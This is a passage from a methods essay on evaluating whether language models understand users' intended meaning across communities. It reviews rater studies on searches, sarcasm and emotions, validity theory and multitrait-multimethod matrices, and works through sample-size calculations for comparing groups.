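For *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors picked from their own Google histories. In six experiments, assessors saw two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer if they had typed the query. Each assessor judged her own queries and five from other people, with nothing on the screen to show which were hers. In five of the experiments, one set was worse on average by design, so the researchers knew which choice was right.

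The owners of the queries chose the better set more reliably in all five, although the difference was significant in only three. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), their advantage ranged from 0.003 to 0.049. Even a small advantage can save a lot of work, as the number of raters needed to detect the better set shows:

| How the researchers made one set worse | Owners needed | Other raters needed | Saving |
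|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced results 12–20 with results 42–50 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| Swapped two high results with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| Moved results 11 and 12 up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Moved result 21 up to fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| Searched without the query's third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

The last row is the closest to a test of intent, because removing a word from a query, such as "Mastercard" from "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", slightly changes the request. But the better set in that experiment was Google's actual top ten, which some owners may have remembered from their original search. Memory is less likely to explain the 21 per cent saving in the first row, where neither set resembled the original results.

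The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Other raters disliked it, while owners were roughly neutral. The owners' ratings were closer to how live users had reacted. Chouldechova and Mease couldn't publish the details, so readers can't check this comparison.

Microsoft uses searchers' own ratings to choose among outside raters for its search engine, Bing. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes about 2.5 million pairs of results that people rated during or soon after their own searches. Compared with typical crowd workers, the best crowd workers matched these ratings 19 per cent more accurately, employees 24 per cent and GPT-4 28 per cent. The comparison favours GPT-4, because the researchers chose its instructions for how well they reproduced searchers' preferences. It also doesn't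 separate different communities of searchers.

### Readers who weren't in the conversation

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) asked outsiders to rate 1,920 conversations whose users had already rated the chatbot on qualities such as empathy and politeness. For single conversations, the outsiders' scores correlated with the users' at only 0.32, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.58. The outsiders also hardly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance, as kappa does) between 0.05 and 0.11. The users were acting out situations that the researchers had assigned, so even they had no real need for the chatbot to understand them.

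Sarcasm is closer to the problem of intent, because the writer doesn't mean what she literally writes. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for sarcastic and sincere tweets they had posted. The users also had to explain why each sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and reword it sincerely, which made mislabelling harder. Three other people then labelled the tweets, and their majority label matched the writers' labels with an F-score of 0.616, where 1 would be perfect.

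Existing sarcasm detectors reached F-scores of up to 0.874 on older datasets, whose labels came from hashtags or outside raters, but no more than 0.364 on a new dataset labeled by the tweets' writers. Who supplied the labels may not explain the whole drop, because only about one tweet in six in the new dataset is sarcastic, and a high F-score is harder to reach for a rare category.

Outside raters did even worse with emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts using a set of 28 labels. Outside raters' agreement with the writers ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. One writer introduced a pet dove and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, though the text stated none of these. Some writers also labelled plainly emotional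 posts "neutral", and nobody can verify what they felt.

### When the choice of rater changes little

Disagreement about individual items doesn't always change which system ranks highest. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two new annotators per topic relabelled a standard collection of search queries. They often disagreed with the original labels, yet the ranking of search systems stayed stable. When the researchers scored the annotators as if they were search systems, they reached only about 0.81 out of 1 on a common measure of the top ten results. A system that scores higher may have learned the original judges' preferences.

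A stable ranking of systems is not enough for someone comparing groups of users, because the measured gap between the groups can still be wrong, as it can with proxies such as fluency. Similarly, in Svikhnushina and Pu's results, users rated chatbots significantly differently in happy and unhappy situations, but the outsiders' ratings showed no significant difference.

### Do raters from the same community read better?

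Li and colleagues tested this with six raters per post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from her on at least two of these. The raters who shared her background did better, but how much better depends on the calculation:

| Measure of agreement with the writer | Same background | Different background |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 of individual raters | 0.30 | 0.28 |
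| Average recall of individual raters | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Median F1 of the majority verdict on each post | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The last row exaggerates the difference. A majority verdict often contains none of the writer's emotions and scores zero. The median is zero if this happens on slightly more than half of the posts, but much higher if it happens on slightly fewer. The difference between individual raters is real but small. A majority vote of five language models did better than either group, with a median of 0.40.

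In *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, Oprea and Magdy (2020) compared writers' own sarcasm labels with the judgments of readers of different ages, genders, countries and language backgrounds. Age and being a native English speaker significantly affected whether readers recognised intended sarcasm. The paper's introduction also lists gender, while its abstract also lists country. When readers could see the writer's profile and surrounding tweets, the effects of native language and gender weakened, but age still mattered. Some of the advantage insiders seem to have may therefore come from context that a tester can give to other raters.

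Both papers by Oprea and Magdy describe an earlier study in which Joshi and colleagues had Indian linguists relabel tweets that Americans had labelled for sarcasm. Raters from different countries disagreed more than raters from the same country. This doesn't show which raters read the tweets correctly, because the people who wrote the tweets never said whether they were being sarcastic.

None of these experiments tested dialect, where an outsider may lack both the grammar and the background. In the maths-grading study, a researcher reversed a pupil's meaning while standardising a double negative. An AAE speaker would be less likely to make that mistake, but how much less likely is unknown. A tester would need to know this to choose between one insider and a panel.

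### One insider or a majority of five?

Suppose one rater in five belongs to the requester's community and reads her requests correctly 90 per cent of the time. The other raters are right 50 per cent of the time, and every request has two possible readings. A rater drawn at random is then right with probability

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

A majority of five such raters is right if at least three of them are. With independent mistakes, the probability is

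10 × 0.58³ × 0.42² + 5 × 0.58⁴ × 0.42 + 0.58⁵ = 0.65

So the panel is right about 65 per cent of the time and a single insider 90 per cent. In principle a larger panel would catch up, but only if its members make unrelated mistakes. Outsiders who share a default reading tend to go wrong on the same requests, as FinInteract's annotators did when they nearly all agreed and mostly wrote down the default answer. Suppose that outsiders are all right about half the requests and all wrong about the other half. Each is still right 50 per cent of the time, but the panels do much worse:

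| Raters on the panel | Correct if mistakes are independent | Correct if outsiders share their mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 5 | 65% | 52% |
| 25 | 79% | 50% |
| 101 | 95% | 50% |

For example, Thomas and colleagues note that someone who types the name of a website often just wants to go there. Raters who don't realise this will undervalue the site itself, and collecting more labels from them won't help.

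The insider's lead also depends on the assumed gap in accuracy. If insiders were right 60 per cent of the time and outsiders 55 per cent, a panel of five with independent mistakes would be right 61 per cent of the time, slightly better than one insider. The small differences Li and colleagues report look more like this case. A tester therefore has to measure the gap for the variety and kind of request she is studying, using requests whose writers recorded what they meant.

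### The requester decides

Using better raters doesn't settle whose reading should count as correct. One answer is that the requester's word is final, since intent is what she wants. Only she had the need, and the studies of searches, sarcasm and emotions all suggest that some of what a person means is missing from the text.

Suppose someone types "How do I shorten my CV?", gets good advice, and then explains that she wanted to remove a blank page. If she has the final say, the model misunderstood her, although no reader could have done better. She should decide what she meant, and others should decide whether a reader could have worked it out from her words and the context. The reply would still be a failure when measuring the share of people served, but not evidence that the model is bad at interpreting requests.

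Requesters can also misjudge what they receive, apart from halo effects and errors they can't see. Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, wrote their own search topics and judged about 207 web pages for each. Two outsiders judged the same pages. The researchers later re-examined 218 pages that they had rejected and both outsiders had accepted. They reversed their verdict on 46.8 per cent, and many of their notes amounted to "I don't know why I missed this".

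The figure probably overstates how careless the requesters were, because they rechecked only the pages on which they seriously disagreed with the outsiders, and they knew the outsiders had accepted all of them. They still rejected the other 53.2 per cent, so two outsiders who agree can easily both be wrong. The requesters' errors were about whether a page met their need, not what the need was, so a requester can be the final authority on what she meant without being the final authority on whether every reply met her need.

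### A competent member of the community decides

Another answer is that a request means what a competent member of the writer's community would take it to mean. Language depends on shared conventions, so it seems unfair to fail a model for missing a private meaning. This standard also works when the requester is absent. It protects people whose conventions outsiders don't share, because an African American English (AAE) speaker's "don't take no breaks" would mean what other AAE speakers understand by it, even if most raters read it differently.

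A hard case is a request for a birthday toast in which the user calls her friend by a slur that their community has partly reclaimed. Some members would hear affection, others would object to the word no matter who used it, and either group could claim to speak for the community.

Members of a writer's community may disagree about whether she should use a word and still agree that she meant it fondly, so a tester should ask them only what she meant. If they disagree about that too, there is no single community reading to use as a label. If the writer left a record of what she meant, it overrides the community's reading, which is an estimate of her intent. The relevant community is the one whose conventions she was using, which isn't necessarily the one she was born into. A Spanish speaker who asks how to "assist" a conference may mean "attend", from the Spanish "asistir", so the request may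 need raters who know how Spanish speakers write English.

### An expert decides

People often ask for help because they don't know a subject, so they may not have the words for what they need. Someone who writes that her phone's "memory" is full probably means its storage, and a technician is more likely to realise this than a passer-by. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared the judgments of people who had written search topics, task experts, and people who were neither. Agreement was low overall, but according to Chouldechova and Mease, the topic writers agreed more with the experts than with the non-experts. Chouldechova and Mease also describe a study of programming and biomedical searches in which non-experts paid too much attention to whether a page contained the query's keywords, much like a reader who stops at the default reading.

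An expert rater may replace what the requester wants with what the expert thinks she should want. Suppose a patient asks how to stop taking an antidepressant, and a doctor decides that she needs help with side effects. If the doctor's interpretation is used as the label, a model that discusses only side effects will be scored as having understood her, even though it ignored her question.

A defender of experts can reply that the doctor can make the answer safe without changing the question. The doctor has strong authority over answer quality, so she can insist that a good reply explain how to reduce the dose gradually and when to see a doctor. But her view of the goal is only evidence about what the patient meant, and the patient can reject it. Bailey and colleagues similarly concluded that non-experts may be able to replace the other two kinds of judge, with some caution, but that the people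 who wrote the topics are preferable.

### Nobody decides

A tester can also record how many raters gave each reading instead of choosing one. If seven of ten people think the CV question is about length and three think it is about a blank page, a single label hides the disagreement, which is a sign that a clarifying question might be worthwhile. For some questions, the spread of opinion is what should be measured. For example, Li and colleagues accept outside raters for judging whether a post is toxic, because such tasks benefit from a range of readers' perceptions.

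But a person who sends a request usually meant one thing, even if raters split 70 to 30 between two readings. The shares also depend on who is on the panel. If all AAE speakers read a phrase one way and everyone else reads it another way, a panel with one AAE speaker in five would record the AAE reading as a 20 per cent possibility, although no AAE speaker finds the phrase ambiguous. If a model then earned credit in proportion to the shares, its best strategy would be to always choose the majority reading, which would misread every AAE speaker who used the phrase.

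Recording a separate distribution for each community solves this problem, because the AAE speakers' distribution would then be 100 per cent for their reading. Any uncertainty that remains is among people who know the conventions, and it is worth recording as a measure of how sure the raters are. It should not replace the requester's own answer about what she meant when she has given one.

### When nobody can ask the requester

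For requests whose writers are out of reach, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Collect whatever the requester left behind, such as an attached file, earlier messages or a correction like "no, I meant the blank page".
2. Recruit at least five raters who use the variety she wrote in, with a mix of ages and regions. Choose them by how they speak and write, not by ancestry.
3. Try them out on requests whose writers recorded the intent. In Sakai and colleagues' study, how careful the outside raters were seemed to matter more than the fact that they were outsiders.
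4. Have each rater write down her reading alone, with the context but without the model's reply. She can answer "can't tell".
5. Accept a reading if at least four of the five give it.
6. Return the other requests to the raters with everyone's reasons, including those of some outsiders. Mix in requests that nobody disputed, so that a second look doesn't signal a mistake, and keep both rounds of verdicts.
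7. If the raters still disagree, record the split and treat neither reading as wrong. Give credit to a model that asks which one the requester meant, or that answers both.

If each rater is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, step 5 settles 92 per cent of requests correctly and almost none wrongly, leaving 8 per cent in dispute. Shared mistakes would make the true figures worse. The tester should report the disputed share for each group, because dropping disputed requests could remove far more requests from one group than from another.

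If a lasting disagreement about meaning follows a division within the community, such as age or region, the tester should report each subgroup's reading separately, since an average would describe neither. She can also score the model under each reading. If a gap in scores between two groups of users appears under only one reading, the evidence doesn't establish a gap.

Replacing the five raters with one good insider can introduce errors that are concentrated in one part of her community. Suppose the insider in the earlier example, who was right 90 per cent of the time, correctly reads every request from the three-quarters of her community who talk as she does, but only 60 per cent of those from the remaining quarter. Her overall accuracy is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90. If her readings become the gold labels, 40 per cent of the requests from that quarter get the wrong label, and a model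 that understands those requests correctly will be marked wrong.

Testers can also infer less about a person from their group than they might hope. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), three outsiders read a survey respondent's profile and guessed which of two answers that person had given. The majority guess was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The test concerned opinions, not the meaning of requests, but an insider who speaks for her whole community makes the same kind of guess about people she has never met.

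## How can a score be shown to measure understanding and not answer quality?

To check whether a score from a judge, a panel or the requesters themselves measures understanding, a tester has to try it on cases that could show it doesn't. If the score rises when only a reply's grammar improves, or stays high when a fluent reply answers the wrong question, it measures something other than understanding.

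Benchmark designers often skip this work. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They found that 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evidence of validity was offered for 53.4 per cent, by a generous standard that counted authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intents better. Two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52), so the percentages are rough.

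Bean and colleagues advise designers to test separately any skill a task requires besides the one being measured. For a test of understanding, the main other skill is writing a good answer.

### Three accounts of validity

Freiesleben compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends the causal account, which requires that the property the test is meant to measure exists and that differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute.

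The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane requires evidence to support the conclusions people draw from a score. This avoids the question of whether the construct exists, but Freiesleben argues that it does little to help researchers work out what they are measuring. He prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines a construct by its expected relations to other constructs and to observable results, and a valid score has to show those relations.

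For understanding, the network of expected relations might include a strong relation to outcomes that requesters confirm, a moderate one to accuracy, and a weak one to fluency. If the data don't show these relations, either the benchmark that produces the score or the network could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark first.

Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough to show what a score measures. A tester who defines understanding by behaviour can partly answer this objection by changing which question a reply answers and seeing whether the score changes. This tests cause and effect without making any claim about the model's inner workings. She therefore needs both a table of correlations and an experiment.

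### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced the standard table of correlations in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* and pointed out that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other things. In a 1936 study, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with a test of mental alertness that used the same kind of task. There was therefore little evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

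Every score reflects both the property being measured (the "trait") and the method used to measure it. To separate their effects, a tester needs to measure at least two properties with at least two methods. In the hypothetical matrix below, requesters and an LLM judge with access to the requesters' records score the same replies for understanding (U), fluency (F) and accuracy (A).

| | U, requester | F, requester | A, requester | U, judge | F, judge | A, judge |
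|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, requester | (0.90) | | | | | |
| F, requester | 0.40 | (0.88) | | | | |
| A, requester | 0.45 | 0.42 | (0.85) | | | |
| U, judge | **0.70** | 0.22 | 0.32 | (0.92) | | |
| F, judge | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| A, judge | 0.30 | 0.25 | **0.62** | 0.48 | 0.38 | (0.88) |

The bold figures show how well the two methods agree about the same property. For understanding, the figure is 0.70, and it has to pass four tests:

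- It must be clearly above zero.
- It must exceed the correlations that share neither property nor method, here 0.20, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.32.
- It should exceed the correlations between understanding and another property scored by the same method, here 0.40 and 0.45 for requesters and 0.35 and 0.48 for the judge.
- The properties should be related in the same order throughout. Here understanding and accuracy always have the closest relation, and understanding and fluency the weakest.

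The matrix also shows halo effects. Understanding and fluency correlate at 0.40 when requesters rate both, but at 0.20 to 0.22 when the ratings come from different sources. The extra 0.2 or so is due to the shared method. If that first correlation had been 0.80, the requesters' "understanding" rating would have failed the third test. A high correlation like the one Gan and colleagues found between understanding and response quality is hard to interpret without a second method.

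The size of the margin is a matter of convention. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) required the agreement between two measures of a trait to exceed its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. Understanding passes narrowly by that rule, since 0.70 is 0.44 above the average of the four correlations in the second test.

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which can't show that a judge is right. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that reliabilities depend partly on which replies the judge scores.

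### What real matrices have found

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) correlates three experts' ratings of news summaries by 17 models. Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81. Ratings of coherence and relevance by the same expert correlated almost as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71, so the experts may have been rating much the same thing under two names.

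An LLM judge did worse. A GPT-4 score designed to measure coherence correlated at 0.65 with the experts' ratings of coherence, but at 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and also of relevance. With only 17 models, chance could account for that difference. Still, a tester who checked only the correlation with coherence ratings would have thought the score a reasonable measure of coherence.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a statistical adjustment to separate halo effects from writers' real skill at several things, then compared the halo that remained. On two sets of school essays, the typical LLM judge showed less halo than either of the trained human raters (a median of 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one set, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other). Replacing human raters with an LLM judge may thus reduce halo, at least for essays.

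Comparing whole benchmarks raises a similar problem, since strong models tend to do well on everything. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks were about as similar to those from knowledge benchmarks as they were to each other. Whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they claimed to measure the same concept.

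BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, appeared to measure reasoning more than bias. One item reads "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. A benchmark of intent understanding could have the same fault if only strong reasoners can follow its questions. Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for general ability, which may explain part of the overlap between capabilities. Testers can reduce this problem by computing the matrix across the replies of a single model.

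Researchers should also compute these correlations separately for each group. *EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment, reports an average correlation of 0.74 for the same symptom measured by different methods and 0.31 for different symptoms measured by the same method. The two figures were 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese data, and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English data, so the pooled figures describe neither sample well. The samples differed in more than language, so language may not be the cause.

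### Crossing the reading with the polish

Understanding and fluency often go together in real replies. An experiment can separate them by using replies that interpret the user correctly but are badly written, and replies that misinterpret the user but are well written.

For the CV question, the tester writes a reply about removing a blank page and another about shortening the CV, each in a polished and a rough version. All the advice is true, so accuracy stays constant. The rough versions have clumsy sentences and a poor order, but a reader can still tell which question they answer. Each requester sees one of the four replies, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of replies that three hypothetical scores mark "understood", for groups A and B:

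| Reply | Valid score | Quality score | Score valid only in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reading, polished | 95 and 94 | 90 and 90 | 95 and 94 |
| Right reading, rough | 93 and 92 | 50 and 50 | 93 and 70 |
| Wrong reading, polished | 8 and 9 | 80 and 80 | 8 and 50 |
| Wrong reading, rough | 6 and 7 | 40 and 40 | 6 and 26 |
| **Effect of reading** | 87 and 85 | 10 and 10 | 87 and 44 |
| **Effect of polish** | 2 and 2 | 40 and 40 | 2 and 24 |

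The effect of reading is the average difference in score between replies with right and wrong readings at the same level of polish. For the valid score in group A, it is [(95 − 8) + (93 − 6)] / 2 = 87 points. In every group, reading has a large effect on a valid score and polish has almost none. The pattern is reversed for the quality score, although the best reply still scores highest.

The score in the last column would pass if the tester pooled her data and group A supplied 90 per cent of it. The pooled effects would be 83 points for reading and 4 for polish, and she would miss that polish strongly influences the score in group B.

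Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose much the same pair of conditions for LLM judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant property unchanged, and change its verdict when a small edit alters that property. They argue that testers should report both results, because a single summary number loses information. For example, a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would look very sensitive to meaning if it were tested only on edits that alter the property.

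Agreement with human labels is weak evidence of validity, because predictors that used only the surface form of replies reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public collections.

After validating the score, a tester can use it to find out why answers fail by supplying the intended reading and seeing which failures remain. In FinInteract, GPT-5's failures fell from 79.8 to 4.6 per cent of the items when Wang and colleagues supplied the reading. The remaining failures are failures of competence, unless GPT-5 also misread the supplied context. The other 75 percentage points come from failing to establish the reading or to use it, though some may also reflect the limit of ten rounds, which mattered less when the model had nothing to ask.

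### How many requests does a comparison need?

Suppose a model understands 85 per cent of requests from group A and 80 per cent from group B. Researchers usually want 80 per cent *power*, meaning that a study would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. They also accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap when there is none. These choices correspond to the constants 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula:

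requests per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05²

= 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025 ≈ 900

The sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting small gaps requires many requests. Detecting a difference between 85 and 82.5 per cent would take about 3,400 requests per group. Scoring errors usually shrink the observed gap, which raises the number further.

The formula assumes that every request is independent. If each person writes three requests, and results from the same person correlate at 0.1, the total has to rise by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The study would then need 1,080 requests from 360 people in each group.

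Pairing can reduce the number. One person from each group gets the same situation, such as a CV with a blank second page, and each writes their own request. Some situations are hard for anyone to put into words, and comparing two people in the same situation removes that source of variation. Let *b* be the share of pairs in which the model understands only the group A request, and *c* the share in which it understands only the group B request.

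pairs = 7.84 × (*b* + *c* − 0.05²) / 0.05²

If results within a pair were unrelated, *b* would be 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 and *c* would be 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and the study would still need about 900 pairs. If the model tends to succeed on both requests or fail on both, *b* might be 0.10 and *c* 0.05. The gap is still 5 points, but about 460 pairs are enough.

### A worked study of two groups

For the paired study, the researchers recruit 460 people from each group, selected by how they speak and write. The groups have a similar mix of ages and experience with chatbots. The researchers prepare 230 situations as pictures and give each one to two pairs. Using only ten situations would be easier, but the result might apply only to those ten.

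As in the experiment outlined for dialect speakers, each person records her need before she writes her request. The researchers check that both records in a pair describe the same need and replace the pair if they don't. They also decide in advance that the main result will be the gap in understanding.

They score understanding by two methods that have passed the crossed experiment in both groups. The requester, with her record in front of her, says whether the reply addressed what she meant. A rater who doesn't know her group then compares the reply with the picture. Both judge one question at a time, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also prefers for LLM judges, to avoid halo effects. Finally, the researchers send each request again with the recorded need attached. The results might look like this:

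| Measure | Group A (%) | Group B (%) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood, according to the requester | 85 | 80 | 5.0 (1.5 to 8.5) |
| Understood, according to the blind rater | 83 | 77 | 6.1 (2.3 to 9.9) |
| Fluent reply | 92 | 92 | 0.0 (−3.3 to 3.3) |
| Problem solved | 80 | 75 | 5.0 (1.2 to 8.8) |
| Problem solved, need supplied | 90 | 89 | 1.1 (−1.8 to 3.9) |

Both methods find a gap in understanding that measuring fluency alone would have missed. Telling the model what the user needs shrinks the gap in solved problems from 5.0 points to 1.1, which suggests that misreading caused most of it. The interval for the 1.1-point gap still includes a gap of nearly 4 points, so some difference in competence is still possible. The researchers should also calculate an interval for the fall from 5.0 to 1.1, because the two gaps may not differ significantly even though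 only the first is significant.

The researchers assigned these needs, so the gap may be different in ordinary use. A smaller sample of real requests would show whether it is, though the researchers couldn't pair those requests in the same way.

### Can understanding be separated from performance?

The crossed experiment and the supplied reading use only the model's behaviour, yet they distinguish failures that go away when the model is told what the user meant from failures that don't. This answers much of a possible objection, that "understanding" is just another name for doing well because we only ever see what a model does.

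The objection holds in some cases. A model can notice that "operating income" is ambiguous only if it knows that companies also report income by segment. If it doesn't, it misreads the request because it lacks accounting knowledge, and whether to call that a failure of interpretation or of competence is partly a choice. Telling the model which figure the user wants would fix the answer, so the test would count the failure as a misreading. Testers should therefore report what information they gave the model, because a fuller statement of what the user needs may also include knowledge the model lacked.

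### When a single success score is enough

Another objection is that users care only about results. The CV owner wants the blank page gone. If it is still there, she has little reason to care whether the model misunderstood her or invented a menu command, so success is the right measure for her.

Whoever repairs the system needs to know which failure occurred, because the fixes differ. A success rate measured in one group of users may also be a poor guide to another. The system that always gave the default answer served 80 per cent of group A but 50 per cent of group B.

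A single success score is enough when someone is only choosing between finished systems and can check the outcome against what each requester needed. For example, a company picking an assistant for its help desk could count how many employees get their printer working. It should count separately for each group of employees, include those who give up, and test the kinds of request it expects. If two assistants solve equally many problems for every group, with equal effort from the employees, the company doesn't need to know which one understood more. It would need a separate score for understanding to advertise that its assistant understands everyone equally well.
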